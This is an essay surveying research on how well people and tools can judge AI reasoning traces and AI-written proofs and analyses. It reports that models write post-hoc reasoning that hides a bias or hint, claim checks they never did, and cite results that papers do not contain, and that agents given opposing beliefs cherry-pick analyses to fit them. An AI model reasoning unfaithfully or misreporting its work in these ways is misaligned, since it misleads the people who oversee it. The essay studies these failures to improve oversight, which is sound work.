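Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in an AI's reasoning influence later ones. They had two AI models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 grade-school maths problems, and split the traces into sentences. To find out whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again. The models ran without randomness, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another AI model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original, and if the two were clearly different, the researchers counted the deleted sentence as an influence.

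Each test question showed a problem and the trace up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the one whose deletion would change the target. As a hint, they saw the beginning of what the model wrote in place of the target. All 80 participants had university degrees. They could earn a bonus for a high score and typically spent 44 seconds on each of the 50 questions.

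They were right 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, a higher degree, familiarity with AI traces and extra time made no detectable difference. Pooling their answers helped a little. On 25 of the questions at least half the participants chose the same sentence, and that choice was right 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but no whole number of questions out of 25 comes to 42%.)

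The average combines two very different scores, 37.8% on DeepSeek's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. A score below 25% suggests that something in the Qwen questions led people towards wrong answers, but there were only about 25 questions per model, so a few odd ones could be responsible.

### Did people misread the argument?

The low scores could mean that people misunderstand how the steps of the argument fit together. Or people may understand the argument well enough, but the model's next sentence depends on something else. Levy and colleagues published four questions on which at least half the participants agreed on a wrong answer:

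| Target sentence | Most common choice | Sentence whose deletion changed the target |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait, is that right?", after adding up the price of 16 glasses | The price of a discounted glass | "Okay, let's see." |
| A 100% increase means doubling | An earlier sentence with the same content | The repairs raised the house's value by 150% |
| Does restarting a download lose the progress made? | The download has to restart from the beginning | A remark about breaking the problem into parts |
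| Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | Seattle has 20 sheep |

These questions favour the second explanation. Without "Okay, let's see", the model went straight to the total instead of stopping to check it. Readers could not have learned this by following the argument, because the phrase asserts nothing. In the question about doubling, people chose the sentence that best supports the target, as a logician probably would have. The sheep calculation needs two facts, both of which the trace repeats elsewhere. People picked one, and the answer key happened to require the other.

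The method also misses much of what a reader would call dependence. Deleting a fact often changes nothing because the model can still read it in the problem. The sentence just before the target often contains the reason for it, but that sentence can't be one of the options because the model would write it again if it were deleted. The method also counts a change of approach as an influence even when the result is the same. In a question about a dance class, deleting "Let me calculate 25% of 16" changed the next calculation from 16 divided by 4 to one that uses 0.25.

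People agreed with one another far more often than chance would produce, so they seem to have read the argument the same way. Levy and colleagues call this consensus a shared illusion. People may be wrong about the model and still have read the text correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they know which steps support which. Researchers could test this by having experts mark the earlier steps that each step follows from, and asking other readers to do the same.

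### Text as argument and text as memory

A model may use its trace as a memory rather than as an argument. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses their memory every ten seconds. Before each loss, the person can read the board and add one word. What they write only has to help them continue, so they may leave out most of their calculations or use a private code.

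Their numerical example is a program that produces the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, calculating each number from all the earlier ones. The program would work equally well if it wrote 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtracted 10 from each number when reading it back. An observer would see clear numbers but misunderstand all of them. The example shows that a trace could work like this, but it isn't evidence that ordinary traces do.

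Other experiments suggest that models often don't need the trace but are still influenced by its content. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers removed the whole trace before the model gave its answer. This changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Answers changed more often when the researchers substituted an incorrect trace, and on one task every model changed more than half of its answers. A false argument in ordinary English should not have had that effect if traces were written in a private code.

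Tests that delete a single step can also miss real influences. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing or removing one step rarely had a meaningful effect. It attributes this to redundancy, because the model can recover the answer from the other steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that a model may write a deleted statement again later.

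Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, used a newer method that avoids deleting steps. They had a model continue its trace 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its original answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94% because it uncovered a sign error, even though the two remarks look equally important.

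They tested whether AI judges could pick out the important steps from the text. Only about 2% of steps changed the chance of reaching the answer by more than ten percentage points. The best judge without special training got only a sixth to a ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. Training helped a lot with traces that ended in a wrong answer, where judges reached roughly half of the possible score, but they reached only 10–20% of it on traces that ended in a right answer. People might do better than these judges, which were fairly small models, but the geometry example gives little reason to expect it.

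Du and colleagues also point out that a step can be logically necessary and have no measured effect on the model's answer. If a model is working out whether a long formula is true, and would get the right answer from any point in the trace, no step changes its chance of being right, but the written argument would still fail if one of those steps were false. A reviewer can therefore check the argument without knowing which steps affected the model's answer. The results are a bigger problem for reviewers who save time by checking only the steps that seem to have decided the answer.

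### What traces do to confidence and trust

A trace might help people judge an answer even if it is a poor guide to how the model works. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten logic problems with help from an AI chatbot. The problems were in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, one saw a full trace before each answer, and one saw a short summary of the reasoning with each answer. The chatbot was right on five of the ten problems.

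| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People in every group thought they had solved about eight problems. Their estimates were almost unrelated to their scores, with correlations of about 0.1 or less. Their confidence ratings after each problem were only five to seven points higher (out of 100) for right answers than for wrong ones, and neither kind of trace improved this.

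The low score in the full-trace group is hard to interpret because that group used a different model. GPT-5's full traces aren't available, so Fernandes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b for this group and GPT-5 for the other two. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally well, but one model's wrong answers may still have been more convincing than the other's. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the final answer. In the fair comparison, between the two GPT-5 groups, adding a summary raised trust by about a fifth of a point and did not change scores.

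Participants who saw reasoning also rated how well it matched the final answer, which is close to judging its consistency. The average rating was 80.6 out of 100 for full traces and 76.9 for summaries, so the group that did worst on the problems gave the higher ratings. People can therefore see a good match between reasoning and answer and still perform poorly, which isn't surprising when half the answers are wrong. The ratings don't show that longer traces seem more consistent, because the models also differed.

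Among people shown full traces, 35% said they relied on the chatbot for answers, and 21% said they worked out their own answer first and then compared. Among those shown summaries, 28% said they relied on the chatbot and 29% said they worked out their own answer first. Someone who already has an answer can use a trace to find where its reasoning differs from their own, which is closer to checking the trace than just reading along.

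Fernandes and colleagues suggest that fluent reasoning made people feel more competent than they were. They base this partly on the finding that people who rated the chatbot as more interesting and exciting also overestimated their scores more. This finding is weak support because the rating doesn't measure how easy the text was to read. Participants also gave the rating at the end, when those who believed they had done well might have rated everything more highly.

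A feeling of understanding can also be misleading. In Palod and colleagues' study of university-entrance problems, participants said whether each trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they said it had, they judged 87% of the answers correct, and 56% of their judgements were right. When they said it hadn't, they judged 36% of the answers correct, and 67% of their judgements were right. The published figures imply that people who found a trace helpful accepted about 89% of right answers and 84% of wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Those who didn't find it helpful accepted about 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. These figures come from only about 200 judgements, and people may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

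People judged answers more accurately when they saw an explanation that argued both for and against them. They accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones, compared with 61% and about 53% for people who saw only the solution. The groups were small, so differences of this size could be due to chance. But an argument against the answer shows readers a specific way it could be wrong, and people seldom look for one unprompted.

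### Traces that help a model but not a reader

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, compared what people want from a trace with what helps a model learn. They trained four small language models to answer questions about which events happened at the same time, using four kinds of trace: raw traces from DeepSeek-R1, summaries of those traces, explanations that an AI model wrote afterwards, and traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. Raw traces led to the highest accuracy for three of the four models.

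One hundred people then rated the traces, with 25 rating each kind. Raw traces got the lowest ratings on every measure of interpretability. They scored 3.34 out of 5 for consistency with the given facts, compared with 4.84 for the program's traces. For having no major gaps, they scored 3.33, compared with 4.72. The program's traces, which people liked best, were among the least useful for training.

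So the qualities that make a trace look consistent to a reader aren't the ones that made it useful to these models. That only loosely fits the idea of a trace as memory. A model may learn more from raw traces because they are longer and more varied, and we could infer little from that about how a model uses its own trace while answering. The participants also didn't have to find any inconsistencies, so they may have rated the raw traces lower for their length and dead ends, even where the steps the model didn't abandon were consistent.

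### Coherent arguments for contradictory answers

Even a reader who understands every link in a trace sees only that one trace. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked AI models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. They kept only pairs for which giving the same answer to both questions would be a contradiction.

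One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that the two places are on different continents, too far apart for "south of" to mean much, and again answered no. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times out of 200.

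Each trace gives reasons that lead to its answer and contains no contradiction, but the two traces apply conflicting standards. A reader who knows where Argentina is could reject the second answer, but that would be a check of its truth rather than of the reasoning's consistency, and the reader could not make the same check on an unfamiliar subject.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions and had each model answer every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was much more accurate on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that the leaning often determines the answer and the model then writes reasons to fit.

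Alternatively, changing the order of the question may change which facts the model recalls. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, a typical model changed its facts but not its argument, for example by giving one film two release dates. Faulty recall could explain many of these, although the changes tended to favour the answer the model was leaning towards. In about 18% of pairs, the model kept the same facts but switched arguments, which recall can't explain.

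Readers can sometimes see unfaithful reasoning in a single trace. On a competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. It found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of numbers for n = 2 that failed, and claimed that a "careful examination" ruled out every larger n. The answer was right, but the trace contains no such examination. Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are better for identifying unreliable answers than for certifying correct ones.

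Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but later work has found related behaviour in newer ones. *DERELAB* (2026) tested six models, including several versions of Google's Gemma 4, on whether a conclusion still held after new information arrived and whether that information strengthened or weakened it. Accuracy on the second question dropped when researchers asked it before the first, so some of the original accuracy had come from describing the evidence to fit an answer the model had already given.

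Du and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-1.7B moral questions with and without a hint that suggested an answer. At least one step clearly changed the model's chance of reaching its answer in 58% of traces without the hint, but in only 15% of traces with it. The model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time, so in most cases the hint seems to have determined the answer before the reasoning began, as the stray note that named option C did in the earlier example.

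None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026, and results from older models may not hold for them. In the tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more faithful, but some newer models did worse than their predecessors. Reviewers may also not see the trace itself. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries of the reasoning. A summary can leave out one of two conflicting steps, so a reviewer may find it consistent even though the trace contradicts itself.

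## What happens when experts review AI output

Hardly anyone in those experiments was an expert on the reasoning they judged. Doctors, mathematicians and statisticians have reviewed AI output in their own fields, but researchers usually asked them a broader question than whether the steps were consistent. The doctors mostly judged whether evidence supported an answer, and the others whether a proof or analysis was sound overall.

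### Doctors and the citations behind an answer

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, for a total of 736 decisions. Each physician first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI system called CORA and the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own. They saw no reasoning trace, and nobody asked them about internal consistency.

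The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they reviewed the output of CORA, the AI system. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question a second time, because no group did that without the AI. The published counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have done better by accepting all its answers.

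The more informative cases are those where the doctor and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

| | Doctor judged that a citation supported CORA's answer | Doctor judged that none did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, doctor wrong at first: doctor changed to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, doctor right at first: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

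When CORA was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer in 92.0% of cases if they saw no supporting citation, but in only 34.8% if they saw one. These rates are uncertain because they come from 25 and 23 decisions respectively, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower rate runs from 17% to 53%. Still, chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this large.

The 92.0% is less impressive than it looks, because doctors who saw no support were slow to change their minds whether or not they should have. CORA was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements, but the doctor's final answer was still wrong in 33 of the 50.

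Doctors who did see support hardly distinguished good advice from bad. They switched to the right answer in 77% of cases when CORA was right, and gave up the right answer in 65% of cases when it was wrong. The high-school graduates in Palod and colleagues' study also distinguished poorly between good and bad advice when they found a trace helpful. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements where the doctors saw support, so switching was usually right. But it was a mistake when CORA was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed.

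Seeing support may not have made the doctors change their minds. They rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor already convinced by the answer may have read the passages more generously. The students in Holyoak and Simon's mock trial shifted their ratings in this way before they settled on a verdict. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary the citations. They suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support the answer, contradict it or are merely on the same topic.

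Their further claim that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer is too strong. Suppose an AI system recommends doxycycline for a pregnant patient with rosacea and cites a guideline that lists doxycycline as a treatment for rosacea. The guideline makes the answer more likely to be right, but doctors generally avoid the drug in pregnancy, so the answer is wrong for this patient. A doctor who ticks "supports" has arguably judged the citation correctly. To reject the recommendation, the doctor has to use a fact about the patient that the citation doesn't mention.

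Doctors have also rated AI reasoning itself. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology*, gave an AI model the records of 200 fertility patients and the treatment plans doctors had already chosen, and had it write the reasoning that led from the records to the plans. The model was given either no examples, five short examples picked at random, or six detailed examples selected by physicians. Senior clinicians who didn't know which was which rated the reasoning based on the selected examples highest on every measure, and saw no significant difference between the other two kinds. GPT-4o's ratings of the same texts didn't reflect the differences the clinicians found.

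These clinicians judged overall quality and could evidently tell thorough clinical reasoning from thin. But every text was an argument for a plan that doctors had chosen, so the clinicians had no wrong conclusions to catch. The same limit applies to *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri, 2025), in which 11 doctors judged whether reasoning traces were correct, because the model that wrote the traces had been given the right answer to each question.

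### Mathematicians agree on the result more than on the error

Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025), in *IMProofBench*, collected research-level problems from mathematicians and had the contributors grade AI systems' proofs for their own problems. To test how reliable the grades were, they had several mathematicians independently grade the answers to 18 of the problems, which gave 144 pairs of gradings.

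| What the graders marked | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Correct end result | 93.7% |
| Invented facts or references | 74.4% |
| Conceptual error | 74.0% |
| Calculation error | 70.4% |
| Incorrect logic | 66.7% |

The graders judged overall correctness. The category closest to internal inconsistency is "incorrect logic", but it covers any flawed step or invalid inference. It also had the lowest agreement, at 66.7%, and the agreement percentages aren't corrected for chance. If each grader marked incorrect logic in 40% of the answers, they would agree 52% of the time by chance, and 66.7% agreement would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.3. The overall grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, had a reported kappa of 0.40.

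Some of this disagreement is probably about labels. If a model relies on a theorem that doesn't apply, one grader might call that incorrect logic and another a conceptual error, even though both found the same mistake. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study also had trouble classifying errors they had located. So the low figure for logic doesn't show that one expert sees a flaw and the other sees none a third of the time.

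Schmitt and colleagues found another cause when they looked at the disagreements. The second grader sometimes marked a correct solution as wrong because they didn't know that a result cited by the model exists and applies. The person who wrote the problem is less likely to make this mistake. These errors also suggest that "expert" is too broad a description, since a professor of mathematics may be close to a layperson on a problem from another branch of the subject.

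They also observed that the mistakes in these proofs are often hard to see. A typical flawed proof contained a single unjustified assumption or false claim, stated confidently and sometimes introduced as a "well-known result". Different models occasionally took the same wrong shortcut, so a reviewer comparing several AI answers could mistake their agreement for confirmation.

### Thirty referees, 39 proofs

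First Proof uses research problems whose solutions nobody has published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report that about 30 specialists refereed 39 AI proofs in June 2026. At least two specialists judged the overall correctness of each proof, and they usually agreed. In one exception, they debated whether to reject a proof or ask for major revisions, because its central claim was probably true but had no proof in the literature.

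That level of agreement may be higher than reviewers would reach alone. The referees could ask one another mathematical questions, although they had to make up their own minds. In several reports, they also compared the AI proof with the human solution, so they would have known where the hard step was.

Reviewers often complained that the proofs worked through routine steps in great detail and then skipped the hardest one, either by appealing to "standard arguments" or by citing a paper that doesn't contain the result. One proof quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement to be proved and attributed it to an earlier paper. That paper contains no such theorem, and all three referees noticed. By contrast, most of the online workers in Park and colleagues' experiment reported no error when a step was missing from a much shorter argument. Specialists can evidently notice a missing step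 in an argument of several pages, at least when the whole problem depends on that step.

Knowledge of the subject mattered even more in reviewing a proof about a randomly changing curve. The proof cited a result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", which allows some exceptions. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a non-expert would have had trouble pinpointing the error, but all three referees recommended rejection.

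A few of the comments concern internal consistency. One submission opened with a statement that its solution was only partial, then continued for the most part as if the solution were complete. In an otherwise correct proof, a referee noticed that a passage describing the strategy didn't match the steps that followed. In both cases, a description of the argument conflicted with the argument itself, and a reader can check for such conflicts without going through every calculation.

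The referees also tested claims against particular cases, much as the mental-model theory suggests. They refuted one lemma (an intermediate result) with an explicit counterexample. A referee also considered what would happen if all the shapes in the problem were enlarged by the same factor. The two sides of an inequality grew at different rates, so the inequality couldn't hold at every size. A single test of this kind covers infinitely many cases, and few people without mathematical training would think of it.

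The referees didn't reject correct proofs for awkward writing. All three accepted one that a referee called "quite difficult to check line-by-line". This may not count against fluency accounts, because the organisers had told referees not to mark down correct mathematics for bad exposition. For the third batch, in October 2026, thirty experts gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution, and a wrong proof could score below zero on correctness, while a blank page scored zero, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). A system called ProofCouncil received full marks for exposition on four proofs. It solved nine of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

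### How many errors did the referees miss?

This can't be answered from the referee reports, because the referees' verdicts are also the standard of correctness. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the reports on 16 of the second-batch proofs into a test for AI checkers. The answer key contains the 24 errors that referees reported in 13 of the proofs and counts the other three as error-free by definition. A checker would get no credit for finding a contradiction that every referee had missed.

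Researchers can handle disagreement between experts more cautiously. For one set of problems, *RMA* (2026) counted a proof as correct only when every assigned expert accepted it, and as inconclusive when they were split. This rule doesn't help when all the experts make the same mistake, such as missing a contradiction, because agreement between reviewers only measures how consistent their judgments are with each other.

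Some evidence suggests that reviewers miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automated checking tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. The company's internal review had missed these mistakes. Outside experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions survived revision. Internal review at an AI company may be partly automated, which weakens this as evidence about human readers. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues more generally that the public expects referees to guarantee correctness, which is what referees are least able to guarantee for long proofs.

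Experts can review AI output more easily once someone has pointed to the problem. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained authors examined 29 errors that an AI judge had reported in AI proofs. They confirmed 26 and dismissed three. In at least one of the three, the AI judge had compared the proof with a longer human one and objected to the absence of a case that the problem hadn't asked for. The result gives little indication of how many of the 26 errors the two experts would have found by themselves.

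### Statisticians reading one analysis at a time

Agreement was lower still when the experts judged data analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions. Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field then read summaries of 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that an AI had produced them. They judged whether each analysis contained an error of method serious enough that nobody should trust its result. The reviewers were judging overall soundness and saw no reasoning trace.

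Of the 40 analyses, 31 received a pass from at least two of the three reviewers. The agreement coefficient, which corrects for chance, was 0.30, and even this may overstate how much the reviewers agreed. The published figures imply that two reviewers of the same analysis agreed about 60% of the time. Reviewers passed 69% of the analyses on average, and two people who each passed 69% at random would agree 57% of the time.

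Miao and colleagues used the coefficient Gwet's AC1 because Cohen's kappa can be misleadingly low when almost everyone gives the same verdict. That reason is fair when raw agreement is high, but here it was not. Cohen's kappa would be below 0.1, which suggests a single reviewer's verdict on one of these analyses carries very little information.

Better reviewers might not have solved the main problem, which was that each agent fitted 100 statistical models and tended to report one that suited the belief it had been given. A summary of that one model can be perfectly consistent. The conflict appears only when someone compares two reports, as with the AI answers about the Ajay River and the salt flat.

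### Verdicts that changed later

Records of real reviews can show errors that no researcher planned. In February 2026, OpenAI posted attempts at the ten problems in the first batch of First Proof. The Sociable quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that at least six had a high chance of being correct, "based on feedback from experts". The attempt at Problem 2 was one of them. Within days, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said the company now believed that attempt was incorrect, after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

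So experts helped build confidence in the proof and also helped correct that confidence. The early feedback may have covered only part of the proof, so it is unclear whether anyone read the faulty step and approved it. But the episode wasn't unusual. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning a number of the submitted solutions almost as soon as they became readable, including some that had looked credible at first. The experts were judging whether the proofs were correct overall, and an incorrect proof can still be internally consistent.

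In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It withdrew them because of a sign error that, according to Retraction Watch, invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said he expected people to find more errors. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts carefully in a day.

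Someone who reviewed either of the two dependent papers alone could have found every step consistent with the others, since the false result came from a different document. In the trace about the slow server clock, a later step revealed the problem to the reader, but someone reviewing separate manuscripts may never see such a step.

Reviewers can also raise mistaken objections. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 reports on ten results that OpenAI announced that August. One early report included an objection to a lemma in a chapter on quantum games. The lemma sets a condition on the probability of failure, written as the symbol for success with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the condition seemed to be about success. The objection made sense for the altered formula, and could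 even have supported a counterexample to it. The project withdrew the objection after somebody looked at the typeset page.

This account comes from people auditing their own review project, so it isn't independent evidence of how well the project works. The project's standards also allow reports that an AI system wrote and a person then checked and adopted, so a human expert may not have made the misreading. A person reading the PDF itself would have seen the bar. The case still shows that a correct inference can produce a false alarm when the reviewer and the author are looking at different text.

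The same audit describes an unresolved disagreement. Two reports on another chapter found no mathematical error, but one recommends minor revision and the other major revision, because several steps are too compressed to verify. OpenAI had also released versions of all ten results for a proof checker, so the dispute was about the written argument more than the theorem. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as "verification incomplete" and decline to average the two recommendations. The same distinction is useful when judging consistency, because a reviewer who found no contradiction may have searched the whole argument or only part of it.

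### Do experts make the same mistakes as lay readers?

Despite their medical training, the doctors looked like lay readers in one respect. In Kim and colleagues' study, a consistent explanation made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. The doctors were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if they thought a citation supported it. The studies differ in an important way, because Kim and colleagues controlled whether people saw an explanation, while the doctors judged for themselves whether a citation supported the answer. But both results fit coherence theories, in which people more readily accept a claim when something seems to explain or support it.

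The mathematicians' mistakes are less like those of lay readers. A gap in knowledge led another grader to reject a real theorem, whereas people solving the puzzles about actors and waiters had all the information they needed but failed to find an arrangement that fitted it. A colleague from the right field could correct the grader, while the theory implies that a puzzle-solver should look for another model.

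Experts seem to disagree about omissions in AI proofs as they do in human proofs. Mathematicians who reviewed each other's arguments disagreed about how much an author may leave out, and the two reports on the compressed chapter disagree about much the same thing. But an omission in an AI proof has different implications, because a careful colleague who skips a step can usually supply it, while the First Proof referees found that AI systems often skipped the step they couldn't prove.

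There is no comparable evidence about illusions of consistency. Researchers could test experts on a diagnosis like the one in which only one of three engineers is right. Princeton students usually failed similar puzzles, and specialists might fail too, because knowing about servers or skin diseases doesn't lead a person to consider what is false. But that knowledge might also help, by making it obvious that two of the explanations can't both be right.

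None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to plant contradictions in long reasoning traces and see how many of them experts find. The traces would need to run to hundreds of steps, with some conflicts between neighbouring steps, some between distant ones, and some among three steps that are compatible in pairs but not all together. Half the traces should be sound, so that researchers can count false alarms. Having people without the relevant training read the same traces would show how much expertise helps and with which kinds of conflict. Researchers could also ask half the readers specifically about consistency and the other half about overall correctness, since an expert looking for a wrong drug or a missing lemma may never compare step 4 with step 15.

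Such a study would take a lot of experts' time. The First Proof referees met for two days to read 39 proofs, each supposed to be at most 12 pages long.

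## Tools that take over part of the checking, and what they leave to people

Expert reviewers have too little time to read everything AI systems write, and they miss errors in what they do read. Several kinds of tool now take over part of the work. Some display a reasoning trace more clearly, some translate it into logic that a program can test, and some have a second AI model review it. Proof checkers verify every step of a formal proof. All of these tools leave something for a person to judge, and that remaining task can be harder to notice than the one the tool took over.

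### Traces shown as steps, code or graphs

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 125 students who each judged ten AI solutions to school maths problems. The solutions had four to seven steps, and nine of the ten contained a planted error, each of a different type, such as a contradictory step or a missing step.

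One group read plain text. A second group stepped through the text with buttons, a third saw the solution as lines of simple code, and a fourth saw a graph that linked each quantity to the ones it came from. The three interactive displays also put the problem and a summary of its numbers next to the solution, and gave each quantity its own colour.

| Display | Correct verdicts | Named the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
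|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Step-through text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive displays reliably beat plain text on accuracy, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. No two displays differed reliably in time. (The paper does report an overall difference in time, but with exactly the same test statistic as for both accuracy measures, which looks like a copying error.)

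The verdicts are weak evidence on their own. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, which is higher than any group's score. Each student also saw only one sound solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms. The figures for naming the wrong step are more convincing, because a student who always answered "wrong" would still have to find the step.

In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, plain text did best and the popular Plan-and-Solve format did much worse. Those formats changed how the model reasoned, whereas Zhou and colleagues kept the same steps and changed only the display. Fernandes and colleagues tested summaries that left steps out, and these didn't improve scores either. So keeping every step and placing the relevant facts beside it may help more than reorganising or shortening the reasoning.

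It isn't clear which feature of the displays made the difference. The code display didn't reveal one step at a time, yet it did about as well as the step-through text, so hiding the later steps probably wasn't the reason. The summary and colours may have helped more, since they save the reader from remembering a number or scrolling back for it. The graph also shows which steps depend on which, but with seven steps at most there was little to keep track of. A graph of several hundred steps could be much more useful than plain text, but it could also be unreadable.

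The displays also had an advantage they would lack in real use. An AI model built them from solutions in which the wrong step was already marked, so the error was likely to remain in the display. When nobody knows where the error is, the model might correct it unnoticed while redrawing the trace, and the reviewer would then approve an argument that the original trace doesn't contain.

### Translating steps into logic

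A display still leaves the search for a conflict to the reader. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe a tool that gives the search to a solver, a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true together. VeriCoT handles each step of a trace as follows:

1. An AI model translates the step into a formula. If it can't, the tool labels the step untranslatable.
2. The solver tests whether the formula contradicts what the trace has established so far.
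3. If it doesn't, the solver tests whether the formula follows from what the trace has established.
4. If it doesn't follow, the AI model looks in the source documents and in common sense for premises that would make it follow. If these aren't enough, the tool labels the step ungrounded.

In the main example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The trace has three steps: Charlie is at most 18, children of 18 or under who live with a parent qualify, and therefore he qualifies. The first step doesn't follow from his birth year alone, so the tool adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. The second step follows from a broader rule in the source document, which covers children under 21. The reviewer gets a list of the added premises and can judge whether each is acceptable,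 which is easier than noticing that one is missing.

Feng and colleagues say that the tool would report a contradiction if the trace had wrongly said "at most 15", but their premise only sets an upper limit of 18. A ten-year-old is under both limits, so the step would be ungrounded rather than contradictory. People know that someone born in 2005 was 17 or 18 in 2023, and they can easily read this into a formula that doesn't contain it.

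A second example shows what the solver can do and how it can mislead. The question is whether connexin hemichannels, a type of channel in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. According to one step of the trace, these channels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass). According to a later step, they let through therapeutic macromolecules. The tool added the common-sense premise that these macromolecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and the solver found a contradiction. As in the outage diagnosis, any two of the three claims can be true together, but not all three. The added difficulty here is that the tool's premise is not in the trace.

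The AI system then rewrote the trace around one kind of connexin channel, called Cx43, and the new version passed, but the conflict remains. In the formulas, the 1,000-dalton limit still applies, Cx43 channels count as connexin hemichannels, and macromolecules can enter them and weigh more than 1,000 daltons. Given that Cx43 channels exist, all of this can be true only if there are no macromolecules. No formula requires macromolecules to exist, so the solver correctly finds no contradiction, but the formulas no longer capture what the trace means.

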